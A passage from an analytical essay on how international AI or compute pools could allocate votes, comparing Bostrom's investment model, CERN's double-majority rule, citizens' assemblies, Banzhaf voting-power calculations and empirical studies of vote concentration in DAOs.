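
Bostrom's model drew a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk. Algon (2025) reports in *Open Global Investment* that some critics doubted investors could rely on property rights in China, or even in the United States. Bostrom replied that this makes the model less likely to come about but no less desirable, and that demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country's financial promises.

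The point about bonds is fairly weak, because a government may pay its debts faithfully and still refuse to let foreigners vote on a technology it considers vital to its security. Bostrom's own paper describes how American officials can restrict the voting rights of foreign investors in defence firms. If they did the same to AGI Corp, foreign investors could lose their votes while still receiving their share of the profits.

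Others complained that the model does nothing about an AI that escapes human control and doesn't lead towards a pause in development. Bostrom answered that escape is a problem for every model of governance, and that governments could add measures to his model. He agreed that anyone who wants to stop AGI altogether should look for a different proposal.

One commenter argued that those who run a company often benefit most, even when thousands of people own it, and that the builders of a superintelligence might design it to favour themselves over the other shareholders. Bostrom replied that government officials and the heads of charities misuse their positions too, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. The commenter suggested looking at research on corruption, but Bostrom doubted that it would help much and thought the answer might depend on how much one trusts the particular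 people likely to be in charge. If so, neither the voting rule nor the form of ownership can do much to reassure a sceptic.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, objected to rewarding the founders and early investors of AI companies. Dai thought they had made a catastrophe more likely, and that the model would give them either enormous wealth or extra influence over the future. Bostrom answered that society shouldn't confiscate money from people who invested under the existing rules, though governments could tax very large gains more heavily. This answers the objection about wealth better than the one about influence, because a tax on profits wouldn't change the founders' votes.

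Dai turned down an invitation to invest in the AI company Anthropic at an early stage. Dai recalls in the discussion of Bostrom's paper that the investors would have bought their stakes through a separate legal vehicle whose manager would have held all their votes. Start-ups commonly use this arrangement. Letting more people invest in an AI company therefore doesn't necessarily give more people a say in it.

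The example also counts against the claim that money must carry votes. People often invest without votes if they expect a good return, and MacAskill relies on this when he offers companies non-voting equity. A small investor can't build a frontier data centre alone, so it can't credibly threaten to do so instead of joining. The defenders' argument applies only to the few members the project can't do without, such as the United States in MacAskill's plan or State A in the four-state pool.

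## The case that money should buy no votes

A shared project can reward its members with something other than votes, even members it can't do without. When America's allies joined the F-35 fighter jet programme, each entered one of three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, how much of the technology it received, whether its firms could bid for contracts and how soon it got access, as Haydn Belfield explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An AI pool could likewise reward its contributors with machine hours, profits or public credit, and let somebody else decide how to run it.

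The main reason to separate money from votes is that a pool's decisions affect many people who paid nothing, which the critics also argue. State A's €2 billion doesn't make it a better judge of what is good for those people. But people who want this separation disagree about who should have the votes instead. Some would give every member state the same number. Others would give them to the people who use the machines, or to trustees or ordinary citizens with no money in the pool.

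### One vote per member

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member state of the physics laboratory one vote on its governing Council. Each state's contribution depends on its average national income over the latest three years for which figures are available. According to CERN's published scale of contributions for 2026, Germany owes 252 million Swiss francs, about 20% of the total and roughly 120 times the 2 million that Estonia owes for the same vote.

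A CERN member state can lose its vote if it falls about two years behind on its payments, but paying doesn't guarantee a vote. India, an associate member, contributes 19 million francs, which is more than each of 11 of the 25 full members contributes. Under the Finance Committee's terms (CERN, 2022), India's representatives can attend most meetings but can't take part in formal votes.

The trouble with equal votes is that countries that pay little can spend the money of those that pay a lot. CERN's convention requires a budget to be approved by two thirds of the states that vote, which means 17 if all 25 vote. The 17 smallest contributors together pay only 23% of the total, but under the convention alone they could pass a budget opposed by the eight countries that pay the other 77%.

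CERN's convention gives the large payers some protection, since a state pays only for the programmes it joins and the Council can cap any one state's share of a programme's cost. They gained more protection in December 1994, when CERN (1994) announced a "double majority" rule on the day the Council approved the Large Hadron Collider. Germany and the UK had held up the collider that June in a dispute over money, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 18 July 1994 vol 557 cc9-10* (1994).

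The Finance Committee must now normally recommend a budget before the Council votes on it. A recommendation needs the support of two thirds of the states voting, and those states must pay 70% of the contributions of the states present and 51% of all contributions. If every state attends, Germany can block a recommendation with the help of one of the UK, France or Italy. But under the procedure that CERN (2023) adopted for the Council, if the committee withholds its recommendation twice, the Council may vote anyway, with one vote per state.

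The states that pay the most at CERN can therefore delay a budget but can't pass one by themselves. This addresses the worry about payers' money well, as long as no single state pays too much. In the four-state pool, A pays 40%, so a 70% rule would let it block any recommendation alone. The United States would have the same power in MacAskill's project, because it would pay well over half the cost.

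CERN's members also risk less in a vote than an AI pool's members would. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available, so an outvoted country may lose little more than an experiment it wanted. In an AI pool, a country outvoted on whether to release a powerful model could lose a military advantage, so it would probably want more protection before joining.

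### What two AI proposals leave open

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international body that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else. All members would share the benefits, which might begin with medical discoveries. Any country could join, but only researchers who passed checks on their expertise, security and conflicts of interest could work on the most advanced systems.

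The proposal has no voting rule and no formula for what each country would pay. Yet someone would have to decide when a system was safe enough for the researchers to start building a more capable one. The plan is compatible with equal votes, votes by contribution or a panel of scientists. The choice of rule would matter more than at most laboratories, because a member that disliked a decision couldn't take its money to a rival. Hausenloy and colleagues also set aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

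Belfield's partnership would include only the United States, its allies and leading Western companies. He considers requiring everyone to agree, giving each state one vote, and copying the International Monetary Fund, where every member gets the same number of basic votes, plus more for its funding. He thinks all three risk gridlock or decisions the US government opposes. He expects the United States to make the main decisions itself after notifying or consulting the others, who would have no formal right to decide anything.

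The allies could still negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later and leave. Belfield argues that the United States would have to keep most of them broadly supportive because it needs their money, chips and researchers. He leaves the partnership's structure and funding for the participating states to negotiate. Money would buy no votes under this arrangement, but the country likely to contribute most would be in charge anyway. Taking votes away from contributors therefore does little for the smaller members unless those votes go to someone else.

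### Government by the users

Garrido-Merchán would let the people who use a compute pool help to set its rules. Ostrom found that groups of users had run some shared resources for centuries, without a private owner or a government in charge. She identified eight features that they tended to share, which might look like this in a compute pool:

| Ostrom's principle | Example in a compute pool |
|---|---|
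| Clear boundaries | The pool lists its machines and who may use them |
| Rules that fit local conditions and match burdens to benefits | Labs that take more hours contribute more money or work |
| Users help to change the rules | Labs elect the board that allocates hours |
| Monitors answer to the users | Labs choose the auditor who checks how they use their hours |
| Penalties that fit the offence | A lab gets a warning first, then loses some of its hours |
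| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A panel of users hears complaints within days |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | The ministry that paid for the machines doesn't overrule the board |
| Smaller bodies within larger ones | A council divides hours among universities, and each university divides its own |

The large public pools are still far from being governed by their users. Garrido-Merchán finds this in both EuroHPC and the US National AI Research Resource, a programme to give researchers computing power and data. In the American programme, administrators decide who is eligible and how much they get.

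The nearest real example is probably BigScience, an open collaboration of scientists that built the language model BLOOM on a national supercomputer. Garrido-Merchán rates it highly for collective decision-making. But the scientists were running one project with a public grant of computing time, so BigScience is weak evidence that users could divide scarce computing time among rival labs.

Ostrom's own cases also differ from compute. It is hard to keep people out of a fishery, so its users must agree on limits or they will ruin it, whereas the operator of a data centre can lock anyone out in seconds. And if a ministry buys the machines, the users are largely spending someone else's money, which conflicts with Ostrom's principle that burdens should match benefits. Garrido-Merchán recognises this tension between paying for a pool and sharing control of it, but doesn't resolve it.

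Users may also lack the expertise for some decisions. A biologist who needs a few thousand chip-hours to study proteins may know nothing about electricity contracts or how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Garrido-Merchán suggests an elected allocation board or a council of user institutions, either of which could hire specialists. But users do know better than a ministry which jobs are stuck in the queue. He also cites the political scientist James Scott, who argued that central planners fail when they suppress such practical local knowledge.

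That reply is convincing about machine hours but less so about whether to release a model, because users who want the model for their own work have a reason to play down its risks. Most users may not vote, either. In a pool with thousands of users, one vote matters as little as a small shareholder's, so Downs's argument about ignorant voters applies too, and a few keen labs could end up writing the rules. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) makes a related objection, that compute cooperatives move gatekeeping from investors to whoever designs the allocation rules.

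### Trustees and citizens chosen by lot

A pool could instead leave its decisions to trustees who neither pay for it nor use it. A trustee manages something for others and has a legal duty to act in their interests. Garrido-Merchán describes a version in which people pool the rights over their personal data and a trustee exercises those rights for them. Anyone who dislikes how the trustee behaves can move to another trust. The users of a large compute pool might have nowhere else to go, so they would need some way to instruct or dismiss the trustees.

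If the largest contributors appoint the trustees, they can pick people who will agree with them and so regain influence indirectly. If the trustees choose their own successors, outsiders may be unable to correct a bad choice. The founders could divide the appointments among, say, a court, a scientific academy and the member states, so that none of them picks a majority. This would help only if those bodies were independent of the largest contributors.

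Choosing people by lot avoids the problem of appointment more directly. For a 2025 citizens' assembly on AI, the Swiss statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses from French-speaking Switzerland, balanced by age and sex. The organisers recruited members from these addresses. The assembly drew up proposals, and the EPFL AI Center, at a Swiss technical university, published them.

Assemblies like this mostly give advice. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). Governments can often reject a recommendation, though they may have to give reasons. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for assemblies that can set binding goals and limits for AI. It credits Irish assemblies with ending long deadlocks over same-sex marriage and abortion.

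Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a randomly selected council choose a few "constitutions", documents that set out the values an AI model should follow. A company would have to adopt one to get federal contracts. A compute pool could give a similar council the power to set limits on its model spec.

A lottery still leaves room for influence. The organisers choose the question and the experts who brief the members, and someone has to fund the organisers. An attacker who learns the names of a 100-member panel also needs to bribe only 51 people to win a majority. The organisers could keep the names secret until the panel met and let rival groups choose some of the experts, but both measures would make the process slower and more expensive.

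Members of a citizens' assembly can learn a lot from good briefings, but probably not enough to check the statistics in a safety test. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) finds assemblies appealing but thinks supporters need to look closely at which AI questions suit them. An assembly seems better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable than to estimating how much risk a particular model poses.

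### Where the three views part

Critics of stake-weighted voting, its defenders and those who would give money no votes disagree on four points, including whether a large share of the votes amounts to control. Critics think it usually does, because so few small holders vote, while defenders reply that it depends on how large a majority a decision requires.

Defenders and critics of voting by stake also disagree about whether control by the largest holder, State A, would harm the pool's purpose. Defenders expect State A to run the pool well because it has the most to lose, while critics expect it to favour its own companies. Those who would separate money from votes object that even if State A served every paying member faithfully, it might neglect everyone else.

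The dispute over whether contributors would pay without votes is mainly between those who defend voting by stake and those who want to separate votes from money. India pays CERN without having a vote, but its payment is small beside Germany's. Germany pays a fifth of the budget and has one of 25 votes, though the double majority protects it. Neither case shows that a government would put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and let others decide what to do with it.

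Limits on large holders may fail, because a holder might escape a cap on its votes by identity splitting, which means dividing its stake among several accounts or companies. Equal voting has the same weakness, since a university that registered ten labs as separate users would get ten votes. Governments can't easily split into several countries, so limits may work better in a treaty body than in a DAO. If limits do work, a pool could give its contributors some votes without handing control to the largest, and there would be much less reason to give money no votes.

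## How a share of the votes becomes control

State A has 40% of the votes in the four-state pool. How much control that gives it depends on the majority the pool requires, how the other states split the remaining 60%, and which states vote.

In a weighted majority vote, each member *i* has a weight $w_i$, which here is its share of the votes. A proposal passes if the weights of the members that vote yes add up to at least a threshold $q$:

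$$\sum_{i \text{ votes yes}} w_i \geq q$$

For a simple majority, $q$ is just over one half. A member with $w_i \geq q$ can pass anything alone. *De Facto Control* (2017), which applies game theory to the law on companies' nationality, calls such a shareholder a "dictator". If one shareholder has 51% of the votes and another has 49%, the smaller shareholder's votes never affect the result. If every decision needs both shareholders' agreement, one with 1% of the votes has as much say as one with 99%.

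A member can also block a proposal if the others can't reach the threshold without it, which happens when $w_i > 1 - q$. A blocking share is anything over a third of the votes under a two-thirds rule, or over a quarter under a 75% rule.

### How often a vote changes the result

Many large holders can't pass anything alone but still get their way much of the time. The usual measure of their voting power is the Banzhaf index. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, and several people later reinvented it, including the lawyer John Banzhaf.

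To calculate the index for member *i*, list every combination of yes and no votes that the other members could cast. In a body of $n$ members there are $2^{n-1}$ of them. Then count the "swings", which are the combinations where member *i*'s own vote changes the result:

$$B_i = \frac{\text{number of swings for } i}{2^{n-1}}$$

In the four-state pool, B, C and D can vote in eight different ways. Under a simple majority, A's vote changes the result when the yes votes among the other three come to more than 10% but no more than 50%. This happens in five of the eight cases: when the yes votes come from B alone, C alone, B and C, B and D, or C and D. A's index is therefore 5/8.

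| State | Share of votes | Power under a simple majority | Power if 75% of all votes must say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| B | 30% | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| C | 20% | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| D | 10% | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The indices don't have to add up to 1, because two states can both be decisive in the same vote. Under a simple majority, B pays €500 million more than C but gets no extra power. Under the 75% rule, a proposal passes only if A, B and at least one of C and D support it. A then has no more power than B, although it pays €500 million more.

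A's index falls under the stricter rule even though A gains a veto, because most combinations now fail whatever A does. A holder with a low index can therefore still have a veto. The value of that veto depends on what happens if nothing passes. For example, A could keep a model private by blocking its release, or keep training going by blocking a pause.

### Why power can't always match stake

In *Swimming with Whales*, Zhang, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ask whether any voting rule could give holders power in exact proportion to their stakes. "Whales" are very large token holders. The paper's main case is grant voting in Cardano's Project Catalyst. They give an example of five holders with stakes of 10, 90, 100, 200 and 600.

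If votes follow stakes, the largest holder has 60% of the votes. Under simple majority rule, its vote changes the result in all 16 combinations of the others' votes, so its power index is 1 and everyone else's is 0. The holder of 200 owns a fifth of the total but has no more power than the holder of 10.

Changing how stakes are turned into votes, for example by counting the square root of each stake, can't fully solve this. Zhang and colleagues prove that no such rule can make power exactly proportional to stake in every case. Their proof starts with any rule under which owning more never means fewer votes, then lets one holder's stake grow while the others' stakes stay the same.

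As one holder's stake grows, that holder may at some point become able to decide everything alone. Its power is then 1 and the others' power is 0, even though they still own stakes, so power isn't proportional to stake.

Alternatively, the growing holder may never reach that point, as when the rule gives everyone one vote. Some other holder must then be decisive in at least one combination. With five holders, there are 16 combinations of the others' votes, so this smaller holder's index is at least 1/16. The growing holder's index is below 1, so the smaller holder has more than a sixteenth of the growing holder's power. But the growing stake can become a thousand times the smaller one, and power then can't be proportional to stake.

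Voting power changes in steps, even though stakes can take any value. In the four-state pool, every power index is a multiple of 1/8, so no state could have a power of exactly 40%.

Despite the theorem, power can still come close to matching stake. *L.S. Penrose's limit theorem* deals with bodies that have a very large number of voters and pass proposals with half the total weight. Under certain conditions, the ratio between any two voters' powers approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of voters grows. This gives little assurance for a treaty body of four or nine governments, which is far too small.

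A large membership also doesn't do much to limit a holder who keeps a big share while everyone else's is tiny. Leech (2001), in *Shareholder Voting Power and Corporate Governance*, imagines a company with one shareholder who has 30% of the votes and 70 who have 1% each. The large shareholder's vote changes the result in more than 99.9% of the possible combinations of the others' votes, compared with about one in 7,300 for a small shareholder, so 30 times the stake gives more than 7,000 times the power.

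A second large holder can greatly reduce the largest holder's power. Leech calculated the index for 444 British companies from share registers of the mid-1980s. At the insurer Sun Life, the largest shareholder had 22% of the votes and an index above 99%, because the rest of the shares were widely spread. At Liberty, two shareholders each had more than 22% of the votes and an index of about 50%.

*Shareholder Voting Power*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the law professor Jonathon Zytnick, reports the same pattern in American public companies. The size of the largest stake explains only about half of the variation in the largest shareholder's voting power. Adding a measure of how concentrated the other large stakes are raises this to 84%. Among largest shareholders with a 25–30% stake, roughly two thirds have a voting power index above 80%, and nearly a third have one above 99%.

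For an AI pool, this suggests that a member with 30% of the votes should worry the others more if the others are forty universities than if they are three governments. It also means that capping the largest stake, say at 25%, could leave either one member or nobody in control, depending on who else joined.

### How a tiny bloc can win

The same reasoning can make much smaller blocs look powerful. Suppose a body has 10,000 small holders with one vote each, and a bloc that always casts its 200 votes together. The bloc has just under 2% of the votes, but if each small holder votes yes or no at random, it will be on the winning side about 98% of the time.

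If each of the 10,000 small holders votes by coin toss, the gap between yes and no votes is zero on average, with a standard deviation, or typical size, of $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ votes. The bloc loses only if the small holders go against it by more than 200 votes, or two standard deviations. The sum of many coin tosses closely follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, so this happens about 2.3% of the time, and the bloc wins about 97.7% of the time.

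More generally, a bloc of $b$ votes facing $n$ small holders wins with probability

$$P(\text{win}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the normal curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations. Because of the square root, a body with four times as many small holders needs a bloc only twice as large to give the same result. With a million small holders, 2,000 votes would be enough to win 97.7% of the time, and that is only 0.2% of the total.

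The bloc's chance of winning is higher than its chance of being decisive, because it sometimes wins when its votes make no difference. That happens in half of the cases where it isn't decisive, so its Banzhaf index, which is its chance of being decisive, is twice its chance of winning, minus one. Here that gives $2 \times 0.977 - 1$, or about 95%.

### What happens when small holders vote alike

This result depends heavily on the assumption that small holders vote like fair coin tosses. If each has a 52% chance of opposing the bloc instead of 50%, they oppose it by an average of 400 votes. The bloc's 200 votes then win only about 2.3% of the time, instead of almost always.

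The bloc usually won't know in advance which way opinion will lean. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) mentions a simple way to model this, in which everyone has the same chance of voting yes, but that chance varies from one vote to the next, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of five percentage points. Under this model, the typical margin among the small holders in the example grows from 100 votes to about 1,000. The bloc then wins about 58% of the time, only a little better than a coin toss, and its index falls from 95% to about 16%.

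Gelman and colleagues also checked the coin-toss model against real elections. If voters behaved like tossed coins, the winning margin as a percentage would halve every time the number of voters quadrupled. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, states with four times as many voters had margins only about a fifth smaller. The model was also a poor fit for elections to Congress and state legislatures, and for national elections in Europe.

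They then tested whether shared swings in opinion could explain this. For each election year, they adjusted the votes in every congressional district so that the national result was a tie, then shuffled the districts among the states at random. With the national and regional swings removed, the margins shrank almost exactly as the coin-toss model predicts. The model's mathematics is therefore correct, but real voters don't decide independently, because they hear the same news and react to it together.

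These voters were citizens choosing between parties, and holders of tokens or shares may behave differently. But there is little reason to think holders are more independent of one another, since they follow the same price and a single delegate may vote for thousands of them at once.

Leech defends the index as a measure of the power the rules give a member, and says it doesn't depend on anyone actually voting at random. He thinks it works best where shareholders want the same thing and can't tell which option will achieve it, as when they choose between two similar candidates for chief executive. He warns against using it to judge whether a powerful minority shareholder could enrich itself at the others' expense.

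The index is therefore a poor guide to the risk of capture, because it assumes that members vote at random. If a pool split fairly evenly over which of two contractors to hire, a small bloc could decide the vote. But a proposal to sell machine time cheaply to the bloc's own companies would probably unite the other members against it. The index overstates a bloc's power in cases like this, which critics fear most, provided that the other members notice the proposal and turn up to vote.

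Small holders may also tend to vote with a large one. If they rely on State A's briefing papers, A will win more often than the coin-toss model predicts.

### Turnout

Let $h$ be a holder's share of all existing votes, and let $u$ be the share that everybody else casts. The holder outvotes all the others, even if every one of them opposes it, when

$$h > u$$

When a proposal needs only a majority of the votes cast, slightly more than 2.5% of the tokens can be enough to decide the outcome in a DAO where holders vote with only 5% of them, the typical figure in *Concave is the New Linear*.

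The holder needs even less if the others disagree among themselves. If a fraction $x$ of their votes go its way, it wins when $h + xu > (1-x)u$, which simplifies to

$$h > (1 - 2x)u$$

For example, if the others cast 20% of all votes and split 60 to 40 against the holder, it needs just over 4%.

Low turnout also raises the holder's share of the votes cast, which is $h/(h+u)$. In an example from CERF (2025), a finance research group at Cambridge, a shareholder with a 15% stake casts 25% of the votes if holders of only 60% of the shares vote.

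A large holder can often predict how much low turnout will add to its voting power. In *De Facto Voting Power and the Value of Voting Rights*, Agarwal, Karakaş and colleagues (2026) find that low turnout at a company tends to persist, and that investors pay more for votes in companies where turnout is low. They also find that low turnout predicts contentious events, so large holders tend to have the extra power when it is most useful.

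Delegation can raise turnout, but it can also create a new large holder. In the median DAO studied by *Systematizing DAO Governance*, the largest delegate has 41.6% of all delegated votes. A delegate with that share can outvote all the others combined if they cast less than about 71% of their votes, which could happen if just a few of the next-largest delegates are absent.

Absences can also weaken the largest member. If State D never attends meetings of the four-state pool, the remaining votes are 40, 30 and 20, and any two states can outvote the third. A's index falls from 5/8 to 1/2, the same as B's and C's. If C never attends but D does, A's index rises to 3/4. If both stay away, A outvotes B every time and controls the pool.

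### Quorums and absent votes

A quorum can stop a small group from deciding for everyone, but it also gives opponents a reason not to vote. Suppose one holder has 12% of all votes and proposes something that benefits only itself, and the only others paying attention are opponents with 10%. If they vote against it, they raise turnout from 12% to 22%, which could meet the quorum and let the proposal pass.

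| Rule | If the opponents vote no | If the opponents stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast, no quorum | Passes, 12 to 10 | Passes, 12 to 0 |
| Majority of votes cast, 20% quorum | Passes, since 22% took part | Fails, since only 12% took part |
| Majority of votes cast, 25% quorum | Fails, since only 22% took part | Fails, since only 12% took part |
| Majority of all existing votes | Fails, with 12% in favour | Fails, with 12% in favour |

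With a 20% quorum, the opponents' no votes bring the total up to the quorum, and the holder then wins by 12 to 10. The opponents would do better to stay away, but only if they could be sure that nobody else would vote. If other small holders with 8% voted no, the opponents could win by joining them.

Setting the threshold as a share of all existing votes removes this puzzle, because not voting then has the same effect as voting no. The holder of 12% would need other members to vote with it rather than just stay away.

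Requiring a majority of all votes would stop a large holder from passing proposals alone, but good proposals would fail too. If only 30% of votes are ever cast, the body can't pass anything, even unanimously. It couldn't replace a bad manager or approve a new safety rule. Higher turnout can give a large holder a veto. If 60% of votes are cast, a holder with 11% can block any proposal that needs a majority of all votes, because the others have only 49%.

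This is less of a worry in a pool of governments, because they have few votes to keep track of and officials whose job is to attend. A bigger question for them may be what happens to votes that nobody has the right to cast.

### How much control the United States would have

Under MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", companies could buy some or all of the 23% of the equity that Forethought sets aside for later buyers, but they would get no votes for it.

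On ordinary decisions, the United States would have an index of 1 and every other country an index of 0, no matter who bought the equity. Who buys it does matter for major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

If countries buy all 23% and all the equity carries votes, the United States has 52% and needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The eight other founders have 15% between them, so the United States would need nearly all of their votes or the support of other buyers. If the eight had equal shares and no other country agreed, losing one of them would leave the United States with 65.1%, just short. It could still block any major decision, because the rest of the world would have 48%.

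If companies buy all 23%, and only voting equity counts towards the total, the United States has 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, which is enough to reach two thirds alone. The founders' condition would then be the only remaining check.

The result also depends on whether countries in good standing can vote with their 10%. The plan is unclear about this for those that haven't joined. The table counts only equity that carries votes.

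| Who buys the 23%? | Does the 10% carry votes? | US share of the votes | What the US still needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52/100 = 52% | 14.7 points of equity |
| Countries | No | 52/90 = 57.8% | 8 points of equity |
| Companies | Yes | 52/77 = 67.5% | Nothing |
| Companies | No | 52/67 = 77.6% | Nothing |

If the 10% doesn't carry votes, the United States reaches two thirds of the votes alone once companies have bought 12 of the 23 points, compared with 22 if it does.

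The timing of the sales could matter just as much, because the project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. If unsold equity doesn't count, the United States would start with at least 67.5% of the votes and keep at least two thirds until enough other countries had bought shares. It might therefore have the most control over the early decisions, such as which company gets the contract to build AGI.

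The project could instead measure the two-thirds threshold against all equity, including the companies' share. The companies' 23% would then count toward the total but never be voted. The United States would need 14.7 of the other countries' 25 percentage points to pass a major decision, and the eight other founders could block one by voting together.

MacAskill's text doesn't specify whether votes are counted as a share of all equity or only of the equity that carries votes. His summary gives the United States "52% of votes", which fits a count of all equity. The draft treaty makes votes proportional to equity and gives companies no votes, but it doesn't say whether the companies' equity stays in the total. A treaty could settle this in one sentence, and the smaller founders would be unwise to sign one that doesn't.

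The founders' condition would greatly reduce American power if the United States had two thirds of the votes by itself. If each of the eight other founders were equally likely to say yes or no, at least five, the number the United States needs, would say yes in 93 of the 256 possible combinations, so the American index would be about 36% instead of 100%. Each of the other founders would have an index of about 14% instead of zero, and New Zealand would have as much power as Japan.

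Like all coin-toss calculations, these figures assume that members vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. But the other founders would be American allies, and some might depend on the project's American data centres, so the United States might find five supporters quite easily. If the treaty omitted the founders' condition, as MacAskill's draft does, the United States could pass any major decision alone once companies had bought the whole 23%, provided that only voting equity counted.

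The United States also keeps its veto under all of these counts, so it could block the limits on the model spec that are meant to stop the AI from being loyal to a single country. If the developer could carry on without any limits, the two-thirds rule would make it harder for the other founders to protect themselves from the United States, the country they have most reason to worry about.

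## What happened in organisations governed by tokens

Thousands of DAOs have voted by stake, and anyone can look up how many tokens each account holds and how it voted. This makes DAOs a good place to find out what large holders have done, whereas calculations of voting power show what they could do under a given rule.

### Who has the votes

*Systematizing DAO Governance* began with all 7,864 organisations listed in October 2026 on Tally, a website where DAOs hold votes. More than half had never had a proposal, and most of the rest failed other tests, such as having a token with a traceable price. That left 54 DAOs, 52 with usable data on delegates. In the median DAO, the largest delegate has 41.6% of the delegated votes and the ten largest have 97.8%. The largest delegate's share varies widely, from less than 5% in one DAO to 100% in another.

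A delegate's share of the votes can be much larger than the share of tokens behind it, because in many DAOs a token carries no vote until its holder registers it. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* covers 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. In the 36 that require registration, holders had registered only 21% of the eligible tokens on average. If the same were true of the median DAO on Tally, its largest delegate would have 41.6% of the votes, backed by about 9% of the tokens.

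Turnout is very low. In the median DAO on Tally, voters cast 4.3% of all tokens on recent proposals. Turnout among ordinary holders is a little higher, because some of the other tokens belong to the DAO's treasury or to staff who haven't earned them yet. It is still about what you would expect from the theory of rational apathy.

Quorums don't offer much protection. Of the 38 DAOs whose delegates had enough votes to reach the quorum, 24 had a delegate who could meet it alone. Such a delegate can't necessarily pass a proposal, since others may vote no. In 11 other DAOs, the quorum was higher than the total delegated votes, so they couldn't pass anything until more holders registered.

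These figures come from votes held on a blockchain, where software can carry out the result. Many DAOs vote on ordinary websites instead. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) explains that this costs voters nothing but lets the project's team ignore the result. The pattern in website votes is similar. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* covered 570 DAOs that voted on the website Snapshot, and found that the three largest voters cast 68% of the votes on average. In a typical week, a DAO's proposals attracted only 28 voters.

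All of these studies count accounts, which aren't the same as people. Fábrega and colleagues point out that someone with 51% of the tokens could spread them over many accounts and make a DAO look decentralised. An exchange's account can make ownership look more concentrated than it is, because it may hold tokens for thousands of customers. The same large holders also turn up in several projects. *Concentration in governance control across decentralized finance protocols* (Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues, 2025) traced the most influential links between projects mainly to institutions and blockchain software that held large shares in each. Buterin's worry that a large holder may have interests in other projects is therefore realistic.

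### How safeguards concentrated the votes

DAOs introduced registration, lock-ups and delegation to make voting safer or easier. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* argues that all three have also concentrated votes.

Requiring holders to register their tokens before voting can keep a DAO's treasury from voting with its own tokens, but it also keeps out many ordinary holders. Only 4 of the 36 DAOs that require registration have more than half of their eligible tokens registered. One reason is that people leave their tokens on exchanges or in lending services. Many of these exchanges and services either can't register to vote or face pressure not to. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, they hold more tokens than are registered to vote.

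Letting exchanges vote could make things worse. In 2022 Binance, the world's largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap, a DAO that runs a trading service. It withdrew after a public outcry and said it had registered by mistake. Another DAO, Lido, doesn't require registration. Binance is its largest tokenholder and, according to the paper, has enough tokens to guarantee the outcome of a vote.

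Fifteen of the 48 DAOs give votes only to people who lock up their tokens, so that a buyer can't win a vote and then sell immediately. None of these fifteen had suffered an attack by someone who bought tokens to swing a vote. But most holders don't want to give up the right to sell. In the median DAO with lock-ups, holders had locked up only 27% of the tokens.

Four of these DAOs also pay a share of their profits to holders who lock up their tokens. In three of them, the lock-up can last up to four years. Many holders want the profits without the wait, so they use the kind of intermediary that Buterin warned about, which passes on most of the profits but keeps the votes. Convex, one such intermediary, now has 53% of the votes at Curve and 46% at Frax. StakeDAO has 57% at Angle, and Aura has 65% at Balancer.

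In three of the four DAOs, a single voter holds an outright majority, which is much stronger evidence of control than a high concentration index. This doesn't show that the intermediaries have misused their votes, but they earn fees from the tokens they hold and may want different things from the DAOs' other members.

Delegation seems to have done less to concentrate votes than the other two. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow it, it made hardly any difference to the ten largest voters' combined share. It raised that share by more than five percentage points in a fifth of DAOs, and by 19.5 at Gitcoin. One reason delegation concentrates votes is that a holder usually has to give all of its votes to one delegate. The only DAO where delegation spread votes more widely, 0x Protocol, lets holders divide them among several.

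Websites can also steer holders towards delegates who are already powerful. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) reports that the website Tally sorts delegates by how many votes they have unless the visitor chooses another order. Messias and Ide used language models to infer people's priorities from their posts in 14 DAO forums, then compared these with how delegates had behaved. Holders often had different priorities from their delegates. The method has little evidence about most people, since the typical user in 13 of the forums had posted only once or twice. But if holders do pick delegates from the top of a list, a delegate's large following is weak evidence that people agree with that delegate.

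A prominent delegate may also influence members who have not delegated their votes to it. Fábrega and colleagues cite interviews in which DAO members said they tended to vote with influential people to protect their own reputations, because their votes are public.

### Did large holders hold projects back?

The main statistical evidence of harm comes from *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, which found that deposits with a project grew most slowly where a large holder had a middling share of the votes. The paper relates how concentrated the votes in a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) were each week, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), to how much deposits grew the following week. It compares each DAO with itself at other times and adjusts for changes that affected all DAOs in the same month.

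With $H$ for the concentration index, the main estimate is

$$\text{weekly growth} = -0.143H + 0.107H^2 + \text{other factors}$$

At the average concentration of 0.32, a rise of one standard deviation in $H$, or about 0.27, is associated with growth about two percentage points lower in the following week. The paper reports 3.9 points, but that figure leaves out the squared term. With that term included, the slope at the average is $-0.143 + 0.214 \times 0.32$, or about −0.074. The slope reaches zero at an $H$ of 0.67, and above that, higher concentration is associated with faster growth.

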